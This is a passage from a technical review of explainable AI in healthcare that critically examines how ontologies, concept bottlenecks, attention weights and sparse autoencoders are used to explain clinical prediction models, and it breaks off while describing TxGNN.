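Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They excluded patients with only one visit, leaving 7,499 patients with an average of 2.65 visits and 13 codes per visit. They trained Doctor AI on about 70% of these patients and explained its predictions for 1,000 patients chosen at random. To see what the hierarchy contributed, they compared the full method with two reduced versions that drop the group masking. These versions flatten the neighbours and draw a new value for each code from a bell curve fitted to that code's values, treating diagnoses as independent. One also replaces the hierarchy-based distance with plain code overlap.

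The table gives the average fidelity, measured as an F1 score between the tree's predictions and the model's:

| How neighbours were chosen | How they were altered | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 hierarchy | Masking by disease group | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ICD-9 hierarchy | Random numbers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code overlap | Random numbers | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

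The full method performs best in every column, and the team concludes that the hierarchy improves the explanations. The bottom two rows, which differ only in how neighbours are chosen, do not support that conclusion for this step. Using the hierarchy to choose them gives better results with 30 neighbours but slightly worse results with 10 and 50. Any gain comes from the masking, and it shrinks to 0.01–0.03 with 50 neighbours.

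The masking result has a problem too. The team scored each version on synthetic patients held back from its own set, so each version had a different test set. For each patient, the team also trained a second tree on the unaltered real neighbours. The neighbours in the top two rows come from the same procedure, so these second trees should be essentially the same. But with 10 neighbours they scored 0.81 on the masked patients and 0.70 on the randomised ones, and with 30 neighbours 0.77 and 0.67. The masked patients are probably an easier test, because each is a copy of one of a few real people with some diseases missing, while random numbers change every code at once. The easier test could account for about 0.11 of the 0.16 gap between the first two rows at 10 neighbours. The full method may still copy the model somewhat better, but we can't tell how much better from this experiment.

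A fair comparison would score every version on the same patients, preferably real ones. Panigutti's doctoral thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (2022), reports scores on real patients for MARLENA, an earlier method by the same group that uses no ontology. When the black box was a neural network, MARLENA's fidelity was 0.93 on synthetic cases but 0.68 on real neighbours. Almost all of the drop came from one of three datasets, a survey of women's health-care needs in which even the nearest neighbours were far apart. Hospital records with thousands of possible codes may well have the same problem, so Doctor XAI's score of 0.89 could overstate how well its trees copy the model on real patients.

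The paper's second measure, called hit, is the share of 272 disease groups on which the tree and the model agree for the patient in question. It is close to 1 almost everywhere because the model predicts only ten of the groups. A tree that chose ten entirely wrong groups would disagree with the model on 20 and still score 0.93. The hierarchy-based trees trained on 50 real neighbours also scored 0.93, although their fidelity was only 0.10–0.12.

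The model was also weak. Its recall at 10, the share of a patient's actual next diagnoses that appeared among its ten highest-ranked predictions, was 0.350. A baseline that listed the patient's most frequent past diagnoses got 0.383. Doctor AI beat the baseline with 20 or 30 predictions, but the rules explain its top ten. The team notes that accuracy was not its aim, and a poor model is good enough for testing whether a tree can copy it. For a doctor, though, a faithful rule would in this case explain predictions that were worse than a list of past diagnoses. No clinician judged the rules in the 2020 paper, though a later study measured how health workers used Doctor XAI's explanations.

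Another difficulty is that the method makes random choices, so two runs on the same patient can mask different groups and produce different rules. Panigutti accepts this criticism and suggests generating several sets of altered patients and merging the results, which would take longer. The thesis does not measure how often the rules change.

Panigutti's thesis also responds to a more basic objection, that hospitals should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Panigutti replies that a readable model of equal accuracy may be hard to find, and that outsiders can examine a commercial product but can't rebuild it. The thesis tries this kind of examination with FairLens, a tool that looks for patient groups on which a model performs badly and then combines many Doctor XAI rules to see which codes are associated with the errors. In one example, Doctor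 AI missed heart valve disorders in Asian patients over 65.

### Preferring general concepts in the tree

Doctor XAI uses the ontology to create test patients, while Trepan Reloaded uses it to choose the words of the explanation. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) built Trepan Reloaded on Trepan, an older algorithm that copies a whole neural network into one decision tree. Its explanation is therefore global, whereas Doctor XAI makes a new tree for each patient.

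Trepan builds the tree from the top. At each branching point it generates new cases, gets the network's answers for them and picks the feature with the largest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces the uncertainty about the network's answer. Trepan Reloaded multiplies this gain by 1 − IC, where IC is the feature's information content:

IC = 1 − log(number of concepts under the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

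General concepts have many others under them, so their information content (IC) is low and they keep most of their information gain. By the paper's count, "loan applicant" covers 2 of the 13 concepts in a small ontology of bank loans, so its IC is 0.73 and it keeps only 27% of its gain. A feature that is missing from the ontology keeps none of its gain, so it can't appear in the tree.

The ontology's trees agreed with the network slightly less often than plain Trepan's did, on 88.17% of cases against 89.25% for a heart disease dataset and 92.64% against 92.75% for the loan data. The team then had 63 students, friends and acquaintances use the trees. They classified 94% of cases correctly with the ontology's trees and 87% with the plain ones, and took 24 seconds on average instead of 43. When they had to say what a person could change to get a different decision, they were right 67% of the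 time with the ontology's trees and 49% with the plain ones, although the improvement in accuracy was clear only for loans.

These results show that people read the trees more easily, but not that they understood the network better. The ontology can also leave readers with an incomplete or mistaken view of the network. The team wrote both ontologies for the experiment, and the one for loans has no concept for credit history or education, so an applicant who reads the tree can't learn whether the network used either. The same tree begins with gender, partly because the ontology treats gender as a general concept. A reader could easily take this to mean that the network relies on gender most.

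An ontology can also adjust an explanation to its reader. In an example from Confalonieri and Guizzardi, a model predicts a heart attack. A doctor sees the technical details, including an 89% probability, no chest pain and an upsloping segment on the heart tracing, while a lay reader sees "high risk" and "high blood pressure". The example's small ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of no chest pain and an upsloping segment, which is medically wrong. This is only an illustration, but a real system with such an error would give the reader false information about the patient even if the original explanation described the model correctly.

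### Adding up attributions over disease groups

Feature attribution methods can use the hierarchy as well. The most common one, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a profit fairly among the people who earned it. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) gives the formula for the share φ of feature i among K features:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

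The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set, and the factor in front makes the result an average over all the orders in which the features could join. In practice, programs use shortcuts because the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

Codes can be grouped into categories because their Shapley values are additive. *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (2021) describes a prediction as the model's average output plus the Shapley values of all the features. Suppose the average predicted risk of sepsis is 10% and one patient's is 27%. The 17 extra percentage points might consist of +6 for acidosis (276.2), +4 for the mixed acid-base disorder (276.4), +8 for acute kidney failure (584.9) and −1 for anticoagulant use. Kidney failure contributes the most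 of any single code, but the two codes in category 276 contribute 10 points together, so that category ranks first. Without grouping, a disease can look minor just because the classification splits it into many codes.

Sums can also mislead because opposite effects cancel. If one code in a group adds 5 points and another subtracts 5, the group's total is zero, although the model uses both. The result also depends on whether the program groups the codes before or after dividing the points. Suppose a model raises the risk by 12 points only when 276.2, 276.4 and 584.9 are all present. If the program divides the points first, each code gets 4, so category 276 gets 8 and kidney failure 4. If it treats category 276 as a single feature from the start, category 276 and kidney failure get 6 each. Both divisions add up to 12, so an explanation should state which one it uses.

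Researchers can also build the groups into the model. *Structured deep embedding model to generate composite clinical indices* describes a system for detecting pancreatic cancer early that combines features in layers, and reports SHAP values for every layer. These are absolute values averaged over all patients, so they show how strongly a group affects the predicted risk but not whether it raises or lowers it.

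The groups need to be chosen carefully. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tests grouping ICD-10-CM codes below the chapter level by official block and by their first two characters, and notes that the two groupings don't always match. For example, the official block for diabetes is E08–E13, but grouping by the first two characters puts drug-induced diabetes (E09) with thyroid disease (E00–E07), and type 2 diabetes (E11) with low blood sugar (E16). An explanation that adds up values over the group "E0" would therefore mix two unrelated diseases.

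In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) avoid hard boundaries between disease groups. They pick one representative code for each group and measure how similar each of the patient's codes is to every representative. For each code, they rescale these similarities so that the nearest group gets 1 and the farthest gets 0, then keep each group's highest value across the patient's codes. They mainly compute similarity with ICD2Vec, a model that turns the text descriptions of codes into lists of numbers, and mention Wu-Palmer similarity as an alternative. On 418,490 emergency visits and a second, intensive-care dataset, models with these features predicted about as well as models that used ICD2Vec's uninterpretable numbers directly. Each attribution for a model with these features is already tied to a recognisable disease group.

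However, a disease group can have a high value even when the patient has none of its diseases. A patient with kidney failure may score high for a neighbouring group of urinary diseases because the codes are similar. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that the values are neither probabilities nor measures of severity, but a doctor who reads "urinary disease raised the risk" is likely to look for a urinary disease in the patient's record. The method also requires a new model, so it can't explain one a hospital already uses.

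*NEURON* (2026) adds medical text to the attributions without changing them. It ranks the features of an intensive-care model by SHAP value, retrieves related SNOMED CT concepts and has a language model write an explanation from both. It keeps ontology features separate from the others so that the text doesn't mix them. Only the ranking comes from the prediction model, so readers need to be able to tell which source each sentence is based on.

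### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Doctor XAI's rule doesn't establish that the prediction would have been different without the kidney failure, though a doctor might read it that way. Without 584.5 the patient would follow another branch of the tree, but that branch may lead to the same predictions, and the tree is only a copy of the model. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the input that does change the model's output.

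Ontologies complicate such changes because facts imply other facts. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) addresses this for ELH, a simple relative of the logic SNOMED CT's editors use to write definitions. The paper starts from a knowledge base of general statements and facts about individuals. A counterfactual is a version of it with as few changed facts as possible in which an individual no longer belongs to a given class, or newly belongs to it. Suppose a patient's record lists acidosis, which the ontology classes as an acid-base disorder. If only the fact "has an acid-base disorder" is deleted, the program infers it again from the acidosis, so the change must also remove acidosis and anything else that implies the disorder. Doctor XAI's group masking does roughly the same for a single ICD-9 category.

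The method explains classifiers that are themselves logical descriptions, so its counterfactuals are exact for them. To use it on a neural network, someone would first have to train a logical surrogate, and the counterfactuals would be only as reliable as the surrogate.

Some methods called counterfactual instead produce factual explanations, which identify a part of the input that is enough to produce the prediction. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) puts CMGE in this group. CMGE turns a medical record into a hierarchical graph, then hides as much of the graph as it can without changing the prediction. Suppose a patient has pneumonia and an infected wound, and either infection alone would lead the model to predict sepsis. CMGE's approach could keep the pneumonia and hide the wound. Removing only the pneumonia from the record would not change the prediction, because the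 wound is also enough to produce it. A counterfactual explanation would have to remove both infections.

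## Clinical concepts inside the model

Doctor XAI uses its disease hierarchy only to choose test patients, and the model it examines may contain nothing like that hierarchy. Other researchers link clinical concepts to the model's internal calculation. Some build the concepts in before training, so that certain numbers inside the model have clinical names. Others train an ordinary model and then search its internal numbers for patterns that match clinical concepts. Both approaches let an explanation point to part of the calculation, but someone still has to show that this part represents the concept it is named after.

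### A disease code as a mixture of itself and its ancestors

A neural network represents each diagnosis code as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts until predictions improve. A code that appears in only a few records gets few adjustments, so its embedding remains poor. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, addressed this by letting a rare code borrow from its broader categories. The embedding that the model uses for code i is a weighted sum:

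gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ

The sum runs over the code itself and all its ancestors in the hierarchy. Each of these has a basic embedding eⱼ, and the weights αᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. A small network gives every pair of code and ancestor a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Take the mixed acid-base disorder, 276.4, with two of its ancestors, category 276 and the range 240–279, and some invented numbers. If the scores are 0, 0.92 and 0.41, the exponentials are 1, 2.51 and 1.51, and the weights come to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the basic embeddings are (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 1), the mixture is

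0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.6) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.6)

The model then uses (0.4, 0.6) wherever 276.4 appears in a record. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and training adjusts the scores and embeddings together with the rest of the model.

Choi and colleagues tested GRAM on the next-visit task that Doctor AI performs, with patients from MIMIC-III. They mainly used a coarser American grouping of ICD-9 codes as the hierarchy, and the ICD-9 tree worked about as well. The table shows how often the diagnoses of the next visit were among the model's 20 highest-ranked predictions, with diagnoses sorted into fifths by how common they are:

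| Model | Rarest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 4.5% | 7.3% | 18.0% | 23.7% | 62.4% |
| Plain network, each code replaced by its parent | 5.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 63.9% |
| GRAM | 6.7% | 17.9% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 62.7% |

The hierarchy helps most with uncommon diagnoses, and giving each code random ancestors removed the gain. But replacing every code with its parent, which needs no weights, achieved more than half of the improvement in the second fifth and did better than GRAM on common diagnoses. These GRAM figures are for a version whose embeddings start from counts of which codes occur together. Without that start, GRAM reached only 10.2% in the second fifth.

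The paper also presents the weights as an explanation, with four examples from a model that predicts heart failure. For a rare type of collapsed lung with only five sibling codes, most of the weight goes to its highest ancestor. A jaw joint disorder is also rare but has 139 siblings. Its weight goes mainly to its parent, which collects enough cases from the siblings, and to the code itself, which sets it apart from them. Ordinary high blood pressure is very common, and almost all of its weight goes to its own embedding. The weights for flu vaccination, a common code with 103 siblings, are similar to those for the jaw disorder, with slightly more on the code itself.

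These patterns make sense, but the formula has no patient-specific terms, so 276.4 has the same weights in every record. The weights are a global explanation of how the model represents a disease, so a doctor can't use them to see why a particular patient's predicted risk is high.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

Computer scientists call such weights attention. Many medical models use attention over the words of a note or the visits in a record, and developers often display the words or visits with the highest weights as the reasons for a prediction.

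Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on a range of language tasks and rejected it. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient measures, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. The GRAM example shows how this can happen. If category 276 and the range 240–279 both had the embedding (0.4, 0.6), swapping their weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would leave the mixture unchanged, but a reader would draw the opposite conclusion about which category mattered more.

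Wiegreffe and Pinter disagreed in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises their experiments. On some of the datasets, equal weights for every word worked about as well as the trained weights, so attention was not essential to those tasks. When they moved the trained weights into a simpler network, it did much better than the same network trained alone, so the weights contain useful information about the words. They also tried to train a whole model to make similar predictions with very different weights. This was difficult, and the results depended on the task. It is also harder than changing the weights for one prediction at a time, as Jain and Wallace did.

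The survey also covers a study by Serrano and Smith. Words with the highest attention weights generally affected the output more than words with the lowest, but the researchers often had to delete many words before the decision changed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate did not settle whether attention can explain predictions. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) advises against reading a weight directly as an input's contribution. The evidence supports treating a high weight as a guess that the input mattered, which someone can check by removing that input and rerunning the model.

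### Networks wired after pathway databases

GRAM adds a hierarchy to a model's inputs, whereas P-NET uses one as the plan for the whole network. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained P-NET on the DNA changes in 1,013 prostate tumours to distinguish primary tumours from metastatic ones that keep growing under hormone treatment.

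Every node in P-NET has a biological name. Each gene has three input nodes, for mutations, extra copies and deletions, and these feed into one node for the gene. Five layers of pathways follow, from specific to general. A pathway is a series of molecular interactions that does a job in the cell, such as checking the DNA before the cell divides. The links come from Reactome, a curated pathway database, and each layer computes

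y = f[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

where x is the output of the layer before, W holds the weights, b is a constant for each node and f squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. M is a table with a 1 where Reactome records a link and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying W by M entry by entry deletes every connection that the database lacks. This leaves about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same nodes would have over 270 million.

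Each pathway node receives signals only from the genes and smaller pathways that Reactome places under that pathway. But training compares only the network's predictions with the state of the tumour, and never compares a node's value with measurements of the pathway's activity. A high value at the node for cell cycle checkpoints therefore means that its genes are altered in a way that helps to classify tumours, while the pathway itself may be overactive, underactive or normal.

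The team measured each node's importance with DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the model's output for a tumour and its output for a reference input and divides it among the nodes of a layer. Well-studied genes belong to many pathways, which inflates their scores, so the team divided a node's score by its number of links, but only if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. The team also summed each node's scores over all tumours before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel, as they can in SHAP totals for a disease group.

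The gene layer affects P-NET's output directly as well as through the pathway nodes, because every hidden layer makes its own prediction and the output is the average of these. A diagram of the most important pathways leaves out this direct effect.

P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, meaning a 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen metastatic tumour above a randomly chosen primary one. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary and 80% of the metastatic tumours. A fully connected network with the same number of weights did worse, and the gap was clear when the training set had 500 tumours or fewer. This comparison doesn't show whether P-NET did better because its wiring follows known biology or because each node has few connections. Separating the two would take a sparse control with random wiring.

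The highest-ranked genes included *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, all known from earlier research on metastatic prostate cancer, and the less expected *MDM4*. When the team disabled *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the number of living cells fell by about 50–80%. This is good evidence about the gene and shows that P-NET can help researchers choose useful experiments, but it doesn't show whether the pathway nodes represent the processes they are named after. A later reimplementation, *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, reproduced the results and found more stable importance scores than in other deep models. The scores could be just as stable if Reactome contained mistakes, and Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that P-NET depends on the quality of the database.

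### Predicting what a dermatologist would look for

A model can avoid P-NET's problem of unmeasured nodes if experts label the concepts in the training data. A concept bottleneck model does this by first predicting a set of named concepts from the input, then predicting the outcome from those concepts.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system on this plan to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. It uses dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a lit magnifier. The team first compiled a small ontology from published criteria and dermatologists' comments. It lists ten signs of melanoma, including grey patterns, thick branched lines, and black dots at the edge of the lesion. Some apply only to certain parts of the body, such as parallel lines on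 the skin ridges of the palms and soles. It also lists eight signs of a nevus, such as having only one pattern and one colour. A panel of dermatologists approved the German original, and two other dermatologists approved the English translation.

Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They selected the signs that applied and outlined each one. One dermatologist annotated every image and the others annotated 200–300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The team counted a sign as present if any annotator marked it.

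The system is an image network trained on these annotations, and it diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of the ten melanoma signs. Training also penalises the network when the image regions that most affect its output differ from those the dermatologists outlined. It classified 81% of test lesions correctly, averaged over the two diagnoses, against 80% for the same network trained only on diagnoses, so adding explanations did not measurably reduce accuracy. The regions that most affected its output were also far more concentrated inside the lesion than the ordinary network's were. This is reassuring because rulers and pen marks on the surrounding skin can mislead such models, but the team measured the concentration with Grad-CAM, the same technique it had used in training.

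The annotators knew each diagnosis before they chose the signs. This kept misdiagnoses from spoiling the data, but it also means that the annotators were explaining a known answer. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is melanoma will probably look harder for a second melanoma sign. The clearest problem is the nevus label "melanoma simulator", which means a mole that looks like melanoma. Annotators can apply it only if they already know that the lesion is a mole, so it is a diagnosis presented as a visible feature. One annotator chose it for most nevus images, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus. Many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with that explanation.

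Chanda and colleagues name two further drawbacks. A model that has to reason with the signs dermatologists use can't use patterns that dermatologists haven't noticed, and the method needs a field with an agreed vocabulary. Even dermatologists use more than one set of terms for what they see.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

In concept bottleneck models, a concept's value can also carry information other than the concept itself, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model gives "grey patterns" as a probability. Both 0.61 and 0.68 mean that the sign is probably present, but in training the model may learn to give 0.68 to lesions with a surgeon's pen mark beside them. If the diagnosis step has learned to associate 0.68 with melanoma, the prediction depends on the pen mark, but the explanation lists grey patterns.

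*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a cancer model whose concepts cover only a local biopsy, although the outcome also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model can come to store information about the spread in the values of the biopsy concepts, because this improves its predictions. A doctor who corrects a wrong biopsy concept then also changes this hidden information, which shifts the prediction for a reason unrelated to the correction.

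*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes forcing each concept to be a yes or no, which leaves much less room for hidden information. The melanoma system's rule works this way because it only counts how many signs are present. A pen mark could still affect the diagnosis if it makes the network detect a sign that isn't there.

Some models also have a side channel, which passes information from the image to the second step without tying it to any concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage, extra information about the outcome and extra information about the other concepts, and warns that a side channel may carry both.

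Researchers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to everyday photographs and finds strong leakage in an existing model, LF-CBM, whose second step uses class information carried by continuous concept values. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage.

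A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value would. A standard concept bottleneck model scores 0.052, one called ProbCBM scores 0.108, and ECBM scores 0.002. ECBM scores lowest because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain its predictions.

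### Splitting a trained model into features

Most models in use have no built-in concepts, so researchers search for concepts after training. A network may represent each word with a few hundred numbers but have to store thousands of concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore can't find the concepts by inspecting one number at a time.

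A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, describe a common version. It takes the list of numbers x that the original model holds for one word and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a table of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result, f, is usually a much longer list than x, and each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers:

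x̂ = W f + b

Each column of W is the pattern that belongs to one feature, so x̂ is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets how strongly. The result represents each word with a few active features, but these features have no names.

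Wu and colleagues used this on a language model that assigns ICD codes to discharge notes. To label a feature, they listed the words on which it was strongest. They also subtracted the feature's pattern from the model's internal representation of a word, reran the rest of the model and recorded which codes lost the most probability.

The researchers wanted to explain why the model's attention weights highlighted the word "and" as evidence for code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. The autoencoder found that a feature for failed wound healing was active on that "and". The model had apparently stored information from the surrounding sentence at a word with no medical meaning of its own. So the highlight wasn't necessarily an error, but a doctor who saw only the highlighted word would have learned nothing from it.

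To see how often this works, the team collected the highlighted stop words, such as "and", from 8,000 notes. For 91% of them, the predicted code was among the ten codes most closely tied to the word's active features. All the baselines did worse, including random patterns and two standard statistical decompositions. However, the team used the same 8,000 notes to link features to codes, so the result doesn't show how well the links hold for new notes. It shows that the features affect the right codes, but not that the features are named correctly.

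### Features that reflect record-keeping

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a model trained on 5.1 million dated diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model learned to fill in hidden diagnoses in a person's history, and ranked the right one first in 18.3% of cases. Two autoencoders, one for each layer, produced 7,712 working features. When the team replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same over 98% of the time.

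A program described each feature by the diagnoses, ages, dates and other illnesses that accompanied it, then searched for a simple rule that predicted when the feature was active. A separate language model then wrote a summary without access to the rules. The largest group, 2,037 features, mostly indicated that a particular diagnosis was present, and simple rules predicted these almost perfectly. Rules involving a patient's other illnesses fitted much less well, with a median score of 0.51 out of 1, or 0.32 when they also involved timing. The descriptions are therefore least reliable for the features that give a reader information beyond the diagnosis list.

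Interpreting such features is difficult because every diagnosis has typical companions. A feature that is active on reflux may seem to be about gastritis only because reflux patients often have gastritis. Antal and colleagues therefore work out what to expect from the diagnoses alone:

expected share of context b = Σₜ πₜ Bₜ(b)

Here πₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on diagnosis t, and Bₜ(b) is how often context b accompanies that diagnosis in the whole cohort. One feature has 98.6% of its activity on reflux. Gastritis or duodenitis accompanies 99.6% of this activity, against an expected 31.2%, so the feature singles out reflux patients with inflammation of the stomach or duodenum. When the team added an earlier gastritis diagnosis to 128 records, the feature switched on in 98.4% of them. In the opposite test, only 42 of 128 records had an earlier gastritis diagnosis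 to delete, and deleting it switched the feature off in about 41 of them.

Other features reflect how people kept the records. One is active almost only on illnesses that participants reported themselves, with a strong concentration on 1 July. That date is apparently a placeholder for a missing one, though the dates alone might have suggested a summer illness. Moving these events to 15 June switched the feature off in every case, and moving other events to 1 July switched it on in 90.6% of cases.

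Such features can end up in predictions. The team trained a classifier for treatment-resistant depression and rewrote its score exactly as a sum of feature contributions. The ten features it displayed include anxiety, back pain and obesity, but also one linked to recording in primary care and one for events dated 1997–2005. The classifier was weak, with an AUC of 0.64, and used each patient's whole history, including diagnoses made after the treatment had failed. Still, a doctor can see from the breakdown that the score may depend partly on where and when someone made a record.

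The features also change from one training run to the next. The team trained the autoencoders three times on the same model, and only 53% of the well-supported features appeared in at least two runs. A feature that appears in only one run may describe something real, but another team could explain the same prediction with different features. No clinicians tested the descriptions, and Antal and colleagues say a study with clinicians is needed to see whether they help.

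### Features in medical scans

Labelling a feature in an image model requires looking at the images that activate it. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on two image models, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, then described each feature using five of the twenty images that activated it most strongly, along with data such as the type of scan and the organs shown. In a separate run, MedGemma received the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It ranked the true description first for 70 of 100 features from the medical image model, BiomedParse, and 83 of 100 from the general-purpose one, DINOv3, compared with 20 expected by chance.

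This test is easier than it sounds. The 100 features were those whose strongest images most consistently showed the same organs, and the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so they might describe a different part of the body. The judge also saw the same images as the writer, so the test can't show whether a description fits the feature's other images. Scans showing disease were excluded, so the features mostly capture anatomy and scan type, and no radiologist checked them.

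Accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder's features have meaning. In some settings, the study's autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings of an image model with random weights almost as well as those of the trained medical model, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation compared with 94.1%. But the random model's features were much worse at identifying anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65, while the trained model's full embeddings reached 0.91.

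*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at Stanford, looks for features that predict future disease. The team extracted 4,285 features from the abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 14,652 patients, and tested each one against 141 diseases appearing one to four years later. After a strict correction for the 604,185 comparisons, 397 features were associated with at least one disease, and an automated procedure proposed clinical labels for them. One feature, labelled as liver cirrhosis and enlarged veins, predicted later liver cancer in all four patient groups, which agrees with established medicine.

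Holland and colleagues used phecodes, which group diagnosis codes into broader research categories, as one baseline. In a second group of patients from the original site, 69.3% of Glyph's associations replicated, compared with 49.1% of phecode associations. They also compared Glyph with 411 markers that an AI agent had collected from the medical literature. Adding ten Glyph features per disease raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, but made no significant difference for dementia. Only 27% of the original associations remained after adjustment for age, smoking, related features and other factors, so most may have reflected general illness or other conditions.

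The feature with the most associations, I87, matches no known finding and is labelled an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. It often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but this doesn't account for its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest that the image model may have found a sign of disease that medicine hasn't described. I87 could also reflect something about the patients or their care that the adjustment missed. Until someone identifies it, doctors can't check an explanation that cites it.

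Other features mix findings. One combines hardened arteries with disease of the colon, and another combines fluid in the abdomen, around the lungs and throughout the body. The three kinds of fluid often occur together, so the autoencoder may have been unable to separate them. A patient whose explanation cites the fluid feature may have only one of the three.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

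Most of these labels come from the cases in which a feature is most active, which can make the feature look more coherent than it is. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models, points out that a feature can look consistent on its top examples but fail to respond to the same content in other words. In a hospital, a feature labelled "heart attack" might respond to "myocardial infarction" but miss "MI" in the next note. The explanation would then leave out the heart attack, and a doctor might assume that the model had ignored it.

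Labels can also be true but too broad to help. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a model of hospital events. In the model's first layer, 45.7% of the features respond to a single kind of event, but by the sixth layer a feature responds to about 30 kinds on average. The paper classes 92.2% of the sixth-layer features as coherent, meaning that more than half of a feature's activity falls in one category, such as laboratory tests or medications. By that measure, a feature that responds to 30 unrelated laboratory tests would count as coherent.

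Rare concepts may not get a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data in which the true features are known. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, every type of autoencoder tested recovered only the most frequent ones. Diagnoses also vary widely in frequency, so a list of a model's features could include high blood pressure and leave out a rare brain disease, even if the model uses both.

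## Explaining a prediction by a path through a knowledge graph

The nodes and links of a knowledge graph already have names, unlike the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, which someone has to name. When a model makes its predictions from such a graph, researchers can try to explain those predictions using the named nodes and links.

Much of this work concerns drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. Researchers treat it as link prediction. The graph already links drugs to diseases they treat, and a model scores possible missing links of this kind. The explanation is a path of known links, like the one from imatinib to leukaemia.

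### How TxGNN scores a drug

Huang, Chandak and colleagues introduced TxGNN in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024). The model ranks 7,957 drugs for each of 17,080 diseases, about 92% of which have no approved drug. It works on PrimeKG, a graph that Chandak, Huang and Zitnik assembled from 20 databases and ontologies in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (2023). Besides drugs and diseases, the graph's nodes include genes and their proteins, symptoms, body parts and biological pathways.

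TxGNN is a graph neural network. Every node has a list of numbers, and in each round of calculation it receives messages from its neighbours:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σᵣ average of (Wᵣ hⱼ) over the neighbours j that link type r joins to i

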